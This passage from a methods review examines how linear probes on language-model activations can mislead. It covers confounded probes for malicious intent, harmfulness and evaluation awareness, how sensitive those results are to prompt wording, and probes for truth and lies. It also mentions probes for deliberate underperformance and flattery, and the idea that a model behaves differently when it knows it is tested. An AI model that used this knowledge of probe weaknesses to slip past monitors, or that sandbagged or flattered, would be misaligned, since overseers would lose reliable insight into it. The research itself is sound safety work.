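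The other result comes from steering the model's activations from the mean for one reasoning type towards the mean for another, on at most fifteen problems that the model had previously got wrong. With steering, it solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same strength. Five of the twenty random directions did at least as well, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The experiment could only detect a large effect, because with so few problems one or two answers decide the outcome, and even a direction that beat all twenty random ones would only have reached p = 0.048.

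So the study shows that 100% accuracy on three benchmarks is no evidence of three modes of reasoning, because a probe for which benchmark a prompt came from scores the same. This design can't determine whether the model has such modes, but a crossed design could. Each passage could come with three questions, one calling for deduction, one for generalisation and one for an explanation, all with the same number of options. Regressing out the passage or the format would then preserve the differences between reasoning types.

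Regression is more useful when the confound and the label are correlated but not identical. Even then, it has to be done separately within each fold of cross-validation, where each part of the data in turn serves as the test set. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* found that regressing a confound out of the whole dataset before cross-validation can push accuracy below chance, and that the bias disappears when the regression is repeated in every fold. Such a bias can arise when regression forces a class's mean over the whole dataset to zero. If the class's training examples then average slightly above zero, its test examples must average below zero, and the probe learns the wrong sign.

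### Words that give the label away

Vocabulary is harder to vary independently of a concept than layout, because texts often express a concept through its typical words. One solution is to use templates in which only a number changes, as in the emotion study. For computer code, *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares the same token in and out of its role, such as "for" where it begins a loop and "for" in a comment, in a string or as part of a name. The surrounding material follows the same distribution in both sets, so the comparison removes the effect of the token alone.

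*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the words that best predicted the label were removed from the prompts. The paper interprets this as a collapse that reveals reliance on surface features. The probes clearly did rely on those words, but a probe with no useful information would score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probes still separate the two sets of prompts well but in the wrong order, with the malicious prompt getting the lower score in more than nine pairs out of ten. Reversing the probe's sign would therefore give an AUROC above 0.90.

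For example, suppose a probe adds 4 points for a word like "exploit" and subtracts 1 point for a long, formal request. If the malicious prompts have both features and the benign ones have neither, the malicious prompts score 3, the benign ones score 0, and the AUROC is 1. After the word is deleted, the malicious prompts score −1 and the benign ones still score 0, so the AUROC is 0. The remaining signal might be a difference in style, a trace of the deletions or even intent, and we can't tell which from the drop alone. Deleting words also changes what is being asked, since a request for a weapon may no longer be malicious once the weapon is removed from the text. The paper's other test uses benign and malicious prompts that share their vocabulary, so it is better suited to separating intent from vocabulary. It also exposed weaknesses in the standard probes, and training on such pairs helped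 in a small pilot.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* filters out the tokens that reveal a behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. This lowered the AUROC of probes that detect deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o had also paraphrased the prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless.

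The probes were trained on harmful requests in one phrasing and harmless requests in another, and the bread prompts tested harmless requests in the harmful phrasing. The high error rate on these prompts shows that phrasing alone was often enough to trigger the probes. The study did not test harmful requests phrased like ordinary instructions. The probes also raised false alarms on 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

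### Harm and the appearance of harm

Those alarming but harmless questions come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest for both training and testing, so the probes had to learn something other than the words. It studied four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, and always tested a probe on types of prompt absent from its training data, such as figures of speech or historical events.

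The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, reached 0.728. These results are much better evidence than a high score on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, because the vocabulary no longer identifies the label.

Tsatsos then applied the same probes to OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 that are toxic according to the benchmark's own moderation. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. The text classifier's AUROC was 0.640, so in one model the probe's advantage was only 0.03. With the cut-off at zero, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, 29–42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions. When Tsatsos kept the same probes and toxic prompts but used the ordinary instructions as the negative examples, the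 AUROCs were between 0.944 and 0.998.

XSTest shows that the probes respond to more than individual words, and OR-Bench shows that they respond partly to whether a request sounds dangerous. XSTest uses each alarming word in both safe and unsafe prompts, but its safe prompts follow ten patterns, so a probe could learn to recognise those patterns without learning what makes a request harmful in general.

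Tsatsos also tested whether a probe still works after its model is trained further. He applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two models trained from that base: a chat model and a distilled model, trained on reasoning texts written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

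Geometry explains much of this. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the distance between them. In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a distance of about 2.09 standard deviations using AUROC = Φ(distance/√2), as for random directions. The rotation of 35 degrees would reduce that distance to 1.71, giving an AUROC of about 0.89, and the old probe scored 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probe kept more of the distance than the angle predicts, possibly because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to the safety direction.

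The result means that monitoring new models takes less work, but a probe that transfers keeps its confounds. On the distilled models, the old probes flagged 38–68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, a higher share than on the base models, so the cut-off needs to be reset even when the probe still ranks prompts well.

### Predicting the activations from the features

A crossed design needs prompts that someone has to write, and with many suspected features the number of cells grows quickly. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead use a regression to compare correlated features in existing data. Their encoding probe reverses the usual direction: it predicts the activations from a list of features, such as the words, the grammar and the speaker. Its error is the unexplained variance,

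UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R².

Researchers fit the regression once with all features and once without the feature of interest. The increase in unexplained variance (UV) when the feature is left out is that feature's contribution beyond what the others explain.

Suppose that in a crossed set of prompts, being a test accounts for 10% of the variance in the activations and format for 30%. With both features in the regression, UV is 0.6. It rises to 0.7 without the test label and to 0.9 without format, so the increases measure both contributions on the same scale. If all the tests, and only the tests, have benchmark format, dropping either feature leaves UV unchanged because the other explains the same variance. Like Sahoo and colleagues' regression, the encoding probe can't separate features that always occur together, but it would show no independent contribution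 from either instead of attributing the whole effect to format.

In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These figures don't show which matters more to the activations, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity when measured with the encoding probe. In a version of the model trained to recognise speakers, the last layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker's identity, and UV was close to one when that feature was left out. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from those layers, so a feature can be decodable while accounting for a negligible share of the variance. Later layers may still use such a feature, though, and Shen and colleagues stress that their method doesn't establish causes.

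They also tested whether probes for grammar only detect words. In the text model BERT, removing the grammatical features raised UV even when the regression included a vector for each word. They conclude that the activations encode grammar beyond what the words explain, although the words contributed more than the grammar did. This conclusion depends on how well the vectors capture the words. A linear classifier could predict the part of speech from these vectors only 63% of the time, even though many words nearly always belong to one part of speech. Some of the contribution credited to grammar may therefore be information about words that the vectors don't encode linearly.

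Contributions also grow with the number of values that describe a feature. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the words kept about 57% of their contribution in wav2vec2, and they kept about 29% with 10 numbers. A yes-or-no concept has only one number, so comparing its contribution with that of a 100-number description of vocabulary would favor vocabulary. Comparing the same feature across layers or models is safer. The regression accounts only for the features it includes, so an omitted feature, such as the source of a prompt, can still inflate the contribution of any included feature that varies with it.

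## Measuring how much the result depends on the wording

A model can be told in many ways that it is being tested, but studies of test awareness usually use only one. Heidari and colleagues, for example, compared six models using a single set of sixteen contrast pairs. They consider it unlikely that the direction captures unrelated features, because the prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic. Noël tested such an assumption by keeping the task text identical and changing only the announcement.

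### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël wrote six framings that describe an evaluation, such as a trial monitored by an oversight team, a benchmark or a certification, and six that describe ordinary deployment, such as a private chat or an agent halfway through a job. He paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing to make 36 wrappers. For each wrapper, he computed a difference of means at every layer of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. He then used these directions to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances, which labels half the prompts as evaluation and half as deployment. A model's score is how far its AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

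The three wrappers below share one evaluation framing, the oversight team, and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service for an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

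A researcher using the first wrapper would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, but would report the opposite using the third. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15.

The directions also differ between wrappers. When Noël computed a direction twice from the same wrapper, using different tasks each time, the two had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wrappers had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks to a single wrapper therefore makes the direction more precise but no less specific to that wrapper. Eight tasks were enough to bring the direction to 0.970 of its eventual alignment.

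A cosine of 0.37 is still far above what two random vectors in thousands of dimensions would have, so the wrappers have something in common. Directions that differ this much can also have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed steering vectors from the same datasets with different types of prompt, and their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Steering still worked well on mostly the same datasets whichever type of prompt was used, though the agreement was much weaker on individual examples.

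### Generalizability theory

In the table, the 7B model averages 0.178, slightly below the overall average of 0.188. The agent wrapper also averages 0.188, so if the effects of model and wrapper simply added, the 7B model would score 0.178 with this wrapper. It actually scores 0.217. The extra 0.039 is an interaction between model and wrapper, meaning that the effect of this wording depends on the model.

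Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, splits the variance of a set of scores into such parts and calculates how far the scores would hold up under other acceptable conditions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives an introduction for researchers who use language models to grade texts. One first decides what the scores should tell apart, called the object of measurement. In Noël's study that is the models. The conditions that could have been different, here the wrappers and the test items, are called facets. If every model receives every wrapper and every block of test items, a score is a sum:

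score = overall mean + model + wrapper + items + (model × wrapper) + (model × items) + (wrapper × items) + residual.

Each term has a variance. The wrapper's own effect raises or lowers all models equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. The interactions with the model do. For an average over k wrappers and n blocks of items, the reliability of the differences between models is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

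where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi are the variances of the model's interactions with wrapper and items, and σ²_res is the residual variance. A value of 1 means that other wrappers and items would rank the models the same way, and 0 means that the ranking carries over to nothing else. Researchers often ask for 0.80. A second coefficient, Φ, adds the effects that shift all models together to the error. It is the appropriate one for a claim about a score's absolute level, such as whether it passes a cut-off.

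Repeating a measurement under identical conditions can't reveal these errors. In Kishore's simulated example, language models grade learners' written requests. Repeated runs with the same model and prompt agreed closely (0.93 on a standard index), but the reliability fell to 0.74 once other models and prompts counted as acceptable. Using five runs instead of one raised it only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a model whose grades didn't change at all between runs. Its reliability was 1.000, and would have been even if the grades had been worthless. Similarly, the same prompts always produce the same concept vector, so recomputing it can't reveal these errors either.

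### More wrappers or more test items

In Noël's analysis of the four Qwen2.5 models, the model accounts for 0.8% of the variance in its own score. His published coefficients imply the other components. If the variance between models is set to 1, the model-by-wrapper variance is about 45.5, the model-by-item variance 3.4 and the residual 33. With one wrapper and the study's four blocks of items,

Eρ² = 1 / (1 + 45.5 + 3.4/4 + 33/4) = 1/55.6 = 0.018.

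Ten wrappers divide the 45.5 and the residual by ten, which leaves 1/7.2, or 0.14. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Wrappers | Four blocks of items | Forty blocks of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.54 | 0.92 |

With one wrapper, using ten times as many test items makes almost no difference, because the largest error term doesn't depend on the number of items. Adding items helps only after many wrappers have reduced that term. No number of wrappers would be enough to reach 0.80 with the study's own items, but about 280 wrappers would be enough with forty blocks.

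The formula assumes that the wrappers were written independently. Noël's 36 wrappers are combinations of only twelve texts, and he reports that ignoring this raised a reliability coefficient from 0.257 to 0.629. A design that treats the two sides separately would need 56 evaluation framings to reach 0.80. His more favourable estimates are about nine wrappers, if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, and ten for OLMo-2, another model family, where he measured the variance between models directly.

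If a researcher makes claims about only one wrapper, generalizability theory treats the wrapper as fixed and counts the model-by-wrapper variance as part of what the score measures. With the components above, this raises the reliability of a single-wrapper study from 0.018 to (1 + 45.5)/55.6, or about 0.84. A team that repeats its experiment with the same wrapper on new test items will therefore get much the same ranking of models, and may not suspect that another wrapper would give a different one.

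*Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a write-up of a personal project, found a small independent example of the interaction. It computed the direction with and without an instruction to guess between "testing" and "deployment". Adding the instruction lowered the AUROC for Gemma 3 1B but raised it substantially for Gemma 3 4B, where the best layer also moved from the first to a late one.

### Unstated settings and meaningless directions

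Besides the wording, a published description leaves other choices open. Noël wrote several versions of one probing procedure, all compatible with the same description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other component in the analysis and about ten times as much as the model. Reliability was 0.526 with the version held fixed, but 0.041 when it had to generalise over versions as well. Such versions differ in details that papers rarely mention, such as which tokens to leave out of the average. At one point in the project, a difference in line endings between files reversed the sign of a main result.

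Apart from its sensitivity to wording, the score may also reflect differences in vocabulary between the two halves of the test set. A word counter separated these halves with an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone reached only 0.595. The words that best distinguished them were "choice", "choices" and "would" for one half, and "write", "message" and "me" for the other. The evaluation half apparently consists largely of multiple-choice questions and the other half of ordinary requests.

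Noël's sign-flip control shows how high a meaningless direction can score on such a set. He applied it to the published results for four models, using two prompt layouts. The meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, exceeding them in two of the eight cases. In the first layout, one model's published score was at least two standard deviations above its control. In the second, two other models' scores were. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the control in one layout and 0.18 in the other. The notebook that accompanies the published results contains both layouts and doesn't record which one produced them.

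Subtracting the control makes the score more reliable but not more meaningful. In an analysis of seven models, it raised the reliability from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their controls on average, so the more reliable score partly measured how much worse a model's direction did than a meaningless one.

### The two published scaling studies

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested fifteen models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that test awareness grows with model size as a power law, and that this law could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested eleven models and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the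 best AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. In Qwen2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion, and then partly recovered.

Noël could apply just one correction to Chaudhary and colleagues' trend. When he subtracted the score that choosing the best layer would give by chance, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. He could not run the sign-flip control on their fifteen models. Even taken at face value, the trend is a weak basis for forecasting, because a correlation of 0.6 leaves nearly two thirds of the variance unexplained, and with fifteen models its 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.85.

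Manek's most distinctive finding was that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Noël considers this unresolved, because many layers have almost the same AUROC. When he resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the layers in the typical model and 83% in the worst case. In Qwen2.5, Manek reports a shift from 96% of the way through the 1.5B model to 2% of the way through the 14B model. That is larger than the typical movement, so the resampling weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Noël accepts that the shift may be real.

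Noël attributes the disagreement over the direction of the trend to the wrapper. His experiment shows that changing the wrapper can reverse the trend, but not that it caused the disagreement between the two studies. Both studies used the same set of about 200 eliciting questions, which ask the model whether it knows that it is undergoing an evaluation and supply the answer "yes" or "no". Their models differed, and their instructions and layouts may have differed too. Noël himself says that the two slopes were never directly comparable. He also found that two of the released score files have their layers and test items swapped compared with the other files, and that the sign of the published trend depends on which arrangement is right. He has contacted both groups and takes no position on which it is.

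The titles and conclusions of both papers are about evaluation awareness in general, and a single wrapper can't support a claim that broad. A claim restricted to the questions they used would need no sample of wrappers, and it is reasonable to standardise by asking every model the same questions. Manek states that the results rest on a single test set and a small synthetic set of eliciting prompts, and that a probe shows what is recoverable rather than what the model uses. Chaudhary and colleagues' own data suggested that the wrapper matters. When they tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, the default gave a substantially higher score than the other two, and they took this as a reason to use each developer's default.

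They had also left Qwen out of their main analysis, because its smaller models scored unusually high and earlier work had found benchmark questions in Qwen's training data. If contamination caused the high scores, they should appear with any wrapper. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones with 18 of the 36 wrappers. This doesn't rule out contamination, but it makes the high scores poor evidence for it. Manek tested directly for memorisation and found no sign of it, because the models predicted the test prompts less well than they predicted a comparison set. Noël points out, though, that the two sets differ in format.

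*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), a follow-up by the 2025 study's lead author, uses the same eliciting questions and test set and still describes test awareness as scaling predictably. It doesn't discuss Noël's paper. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to say whether a prompt came from a test and to explain why. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations cited formatting or artificial-looking details, compared with 60 to 66% in the two largest. This fits Noël's observation that surface features separate the test set. The probe results also show a problem with measuring an AUROC's distance from 0.5. The largest distance in Phi-3-Medium comes from an AUROC of 0.22, so a probe that ranks the prompts backwards counts as the strongest sign of awareness in that model.

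### How far Noël's result reaches

With only four models, a correlation between score and size would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1 even if the two were unrelated, so noise alone would also produce a range like the one Noël found. To address this, he split the test items into halves and computed each wrapper's slope on both. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set, so the differences between wrappers mostly don't depend on which items were chosen. But the slopes could still reflect peculiarities of one or two of the four models rather than a trend with size.

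Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

| Models | Range of correlations | Positive | Variance due to the model | Reliability, one wrapper and one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

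In every family, the range includes both positive and negative values, and the model-by-wrapper variance exceeds the variance between models. The problem is much worse in some families than in others, though, and the 0.8% comes from the worst one. In OLMo-2, larger models score higher with five of the six wrappers, which may be a real trend with exceptions. The estimates also depend heavily on which models are included. In an analysis of seven models, the reliability for comparing families with one wrapper was 0.00002. Adding a family of very small models raised it to 0.640, because family and size then varied together. Noël doesn't treat the higher figure as a reliability.

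A more basic objection is that Noël's wrappers differ in more than wording. Kishore warns that a rewording that changes what is being measured is a different instrument. A red-team exercise and a leaderboard are different kinds of test, and an agent's job and a private chat both lack a grader but differ in many other ways. Some of the disagreement between directions may reflect real differences between these situations. A study that used several paraphrases of one precisely defined situation would probably find less disagreement. This makes the result less general, but the problem remains for the published comparisons, which report one number for "evaluation awareness" without saying which kind of test it covers.

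Noël claims that the usual score mostly measures how a model responds to a particular wrapper. Models could still have a representation of being tested, and he leaves the causal question to other experiments. His result matters less for a monitor on a single model, because the direction only has to work on the inputs that the monitor will see.

### Seven wrappers for company reports

Probes trained on labelled natural text are less sensitive to the wrapper. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested whether activations can show that a sentence from a company report or news article is about corporate governance. Three human experts labelled the sentences. The wrapper here is the question around the sentence, and the researchers tried seven versions: the bare sentence, a short question, and five that defined governance in various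 ways. For each version, they trained a probe on 1,000 sentences and tested it on another 500.

They compared two methods. The first used a ridge probe for each layer and combined the probes' scores with a logistic regression. The second used concept vectors from a Recursive Feature Machine, which trains a nonlinear predictor and extracts the directions that most affect its predictions. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst wrapper, in percentage points.

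| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept vector | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Average of five concept vectors | 8.2 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Probe, last token | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Much of the range comes from the two wrappers that don't define governance. Among the five that do, the last-token probe varies by 1 to 2 points, while the first concept vector still varies by 4 to 7. With 500 test sentences, differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Averaging over tokens probably helps because most of the tokens belong to the sentence, which is the same in every wrapper. The last token belongs to the question.

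The published accuracies for three models and seven wrappers also allow a calculation like Noël's. With one wrapper, the reliability of a comparison between models is about 0.07 for the first concept vector and 0.69 for the last-token probe. Reaching 0.80 would take about 50 wrappers with the concept vector but only two with the probe. These figures are very rough because they come from only three models, and the difference between the two methods could shrink with more models. The two methods also rank Llama and Qwen differently. With the probe, Llama scores higher than Qwen for all seven wrappers, but with the concept vector, Qwen scores higher for six of the seven.

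The two studies don't conflict, because they vary different things. In Noël's experiment, the wrapper determines which prompts count as "evaluation", so a new wrapper effectively changes the labels. In Hazenoot and colleagues' experiment, the labels stay with the sentences, and the probe can adapt to each wrapper because it is retrained each time. Training on labelled natural text avoids much of the problem where such text exists. For concepts such as being tested, researchers often have no such labels, because the prompts themselves define the concept.

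### Sampling and reporting wrappers

The following procedure is for studies that compare models or claim that a direction represents a concept in general. It takes little compute because it needs no training. Noël ran his ten main models on one consumer graphics card in about six hours.

1. Define the concept and decide which wordings are acceptable before writing any. For test awareness, the definition should say whether red-teaming, benchmarks and hidden monitoring all count. Kishore recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent.

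2. Write about ten wrappers, and more if the first results disagree. They should differ in vocabulary, length, tone and position in the prompt, because near-identical paraphrases make the result look more stable than it is. Three are too few to estimate the variance well, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* notes for the wording of grading instructions.

3. Vary the prompts without the concept as well as those with it. If each text on one side is combined with each text on the other, the analysis should count the texts on each side separately, because six times six combinations are not 36 independent wrappers.

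4. Keep the task text identical down to the line endings. Record the chat template, the tokens included in the average, any truncation and the rule for choosing the layer, then repeat the analysis with one or two reasonable alternatives.

5. Run every model on every wrapper and divide the test items into blocks, so that the interactions can be estimated. Report each variance component with an interval, the reliability for the number of wrappers used, and whether the claim covers other wrappers or only these.

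6. Publish the score for every wrapper, next to the score and spread of a sign-flipped control computed in the same way. An average alone hides a reversal like the one between the agent and the private chat. If the paper reports a best layer, it should show how that layer moves when the items are resampled.

7. Write a few more wrappers after settling the conclusions, and check whether the conclusions hold. *Measured or Real?* (2026) did this for comparisons of models on ordinary benchmarks. Its method had certified which model was better in 93 pairs on a set of science questions, using four wordings of the instructions. With four new wordings, the ranking reversed in only one pair.

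8. Test separately for anything that all the wrappers share. In Kishore's simulation, every combination of model and prompt favoured longer answers, and this bias made the grades look more reliable. If every evaluation wrapper sounds formal and every deployment wrapper sounds friendly, averaging over them will produce a very reliable measure of formality.

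## Testing a probe on new material: truth and deception

A transfer test changes the task texts themselves, not just the wrapper around them. Researchers compute a direction on one kind of material and score it on another that shares the concept but little else. A score near 0.5 means whatever the direction picked up doesn't vary with the concept in the new texts. A score far below 0.5 means the direction tracks a feature that correlated positively with the concept in the first set and negatively in the second. Probes for truth and deception have scored below 0.5 surprisingly often, and these failures helped researchers work out what the probes were detecting.

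### True statements and their negations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and tested each network on a topic it had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes correctly classified 81–83% of plain scientific statements, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% of negated ones. Adding the plain versions of the same statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

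The 37% is well below chance, which is a clue to what that feature was. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest one candidate, which is how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated even in a sentence with a "not", so a probe that detects association classifies plain statements correctly but gets negated ones wrong. The correlation between a statement's log probability and its truth reverses in the same way. In LLaMA-2-70B, it was 0.85 for sentences that place a city in a country and −0.63 for their negations.

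Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes merely detect probable text by training some probes on nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlated at 0.95, but worse than chance on some sets where the two were negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons, half with "larger than" and half with "smaller than", were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The two sets cover different topics and share few words, so the direction these probes found must be more general than either set. However, all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the direction could still represent what people commonly believe rather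 than what is true.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the trouble with negation by using two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement on topic i as

h = μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ_i is the topic's mean activation, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction t_P reverses when the statement is negated. This is the crossed design again, with negation in place of format, and t_P is the interaction between the two.

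Going from false to true shifts a plain statement by 2(t_G + t_P) and a negated one by 2(t_G − t_P). A difference of means computed from plain statements alone therefore points along t_G + t_P, and the distance it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the two directions are equally long, the probe is at chance on negations, and if t_P is longer, the probe ranks them backwards. The formula also fits an earlier finding by Marks and Tegmark in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers, as one would expect if t_G is shorter than t_P at first and becomes longer in later layers.

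Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions in LLaMA3-8B to plain and negated statements on all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. The general direction classified both kinds of statement well, while t_P was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. Their complete classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios. Including negated statements in the training data solved the problem, but a researcher must first think of negation as something to include. Marks and Tegmark found the same benefit from training on statements together with their opposites.

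### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes learn from labels, and the labels record what people know, which need not be what the model has stored. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find truth without labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then standardises the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that the two words themselves no longer separate the texts. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the resulting activations and p is the probability that the probe assigns to "true", CCS chooses the weights that minimise the sum over all pairs of

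[p(h⁺) − (1 − p(h⁻))]² + min{p(h⁺), p(h⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second penalises a probe for giving both texts 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p(h⁺) and 1 − p(h⁻). The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so even CCS needs labels for this last step.

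Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by answering every question according to any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If g is the value of that property, 1 or 0, the probe outputs g for the first text of each pair and 1 − g for the second. The two outputs add up to one, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too.

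A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Wherever a probe's answer differs from g's, the construction replaces each output, p(h⁺) and p(h⁻), with one minus its value. The sum of the outputs is then as far from one as before, but on the other side, and a symmetrical version of the second term is also unchanged. So every probe has a counterpart with the same loss that gives g's answers. The theorems show that such functions exist, but not whether a linear probe can express them or whether training would find them.

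Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they asked whether film reviews were positive and inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The first text in a pair agrees with Alice when she says "positive" and the second agrees with her otherwise, so exactly one text in each pair agrees with her, just as exactly one is true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may represent only whether the same word appears twice, rather than Alice's opinion.

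Appending "Banana" or "Shed" at random had a similar effect. The other two methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the fifty CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. A subtler prompt said that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies, though they did well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer about companies. Logistic regression, which was trained with the labels, worked well in all the experiments.

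Schouten and Bloem (2025) found in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the two terms of the CCS loss don't do what their design suggests. In Llama-2-7B, CCS was 99% accurate on statements about cities. Accuracy was still 98% with only the second term, which has nothing to do with consistency, but fell to 70% with only the first. The second term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in well-made pairs the feature that flips is often the one that varies most. Farquhar and colleagues exploited this weakness.

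Their repair replaces the loss with a problem that has an exact solution. After centring the activations, they look for the direction w of length one that makes

Σ (w·h_i⁺)(w·h_i⁻)

as negative as possible, which requires the two texts of a pair to fall far apart on opposite sides of the mean. The result doesn't depend on random starting weights and is about as accurate as CCS. It also comes with a ranked list of further directions, each with a number for how strongly it flips across the pairs. If the first number stands out, the pairs isolate one feature.

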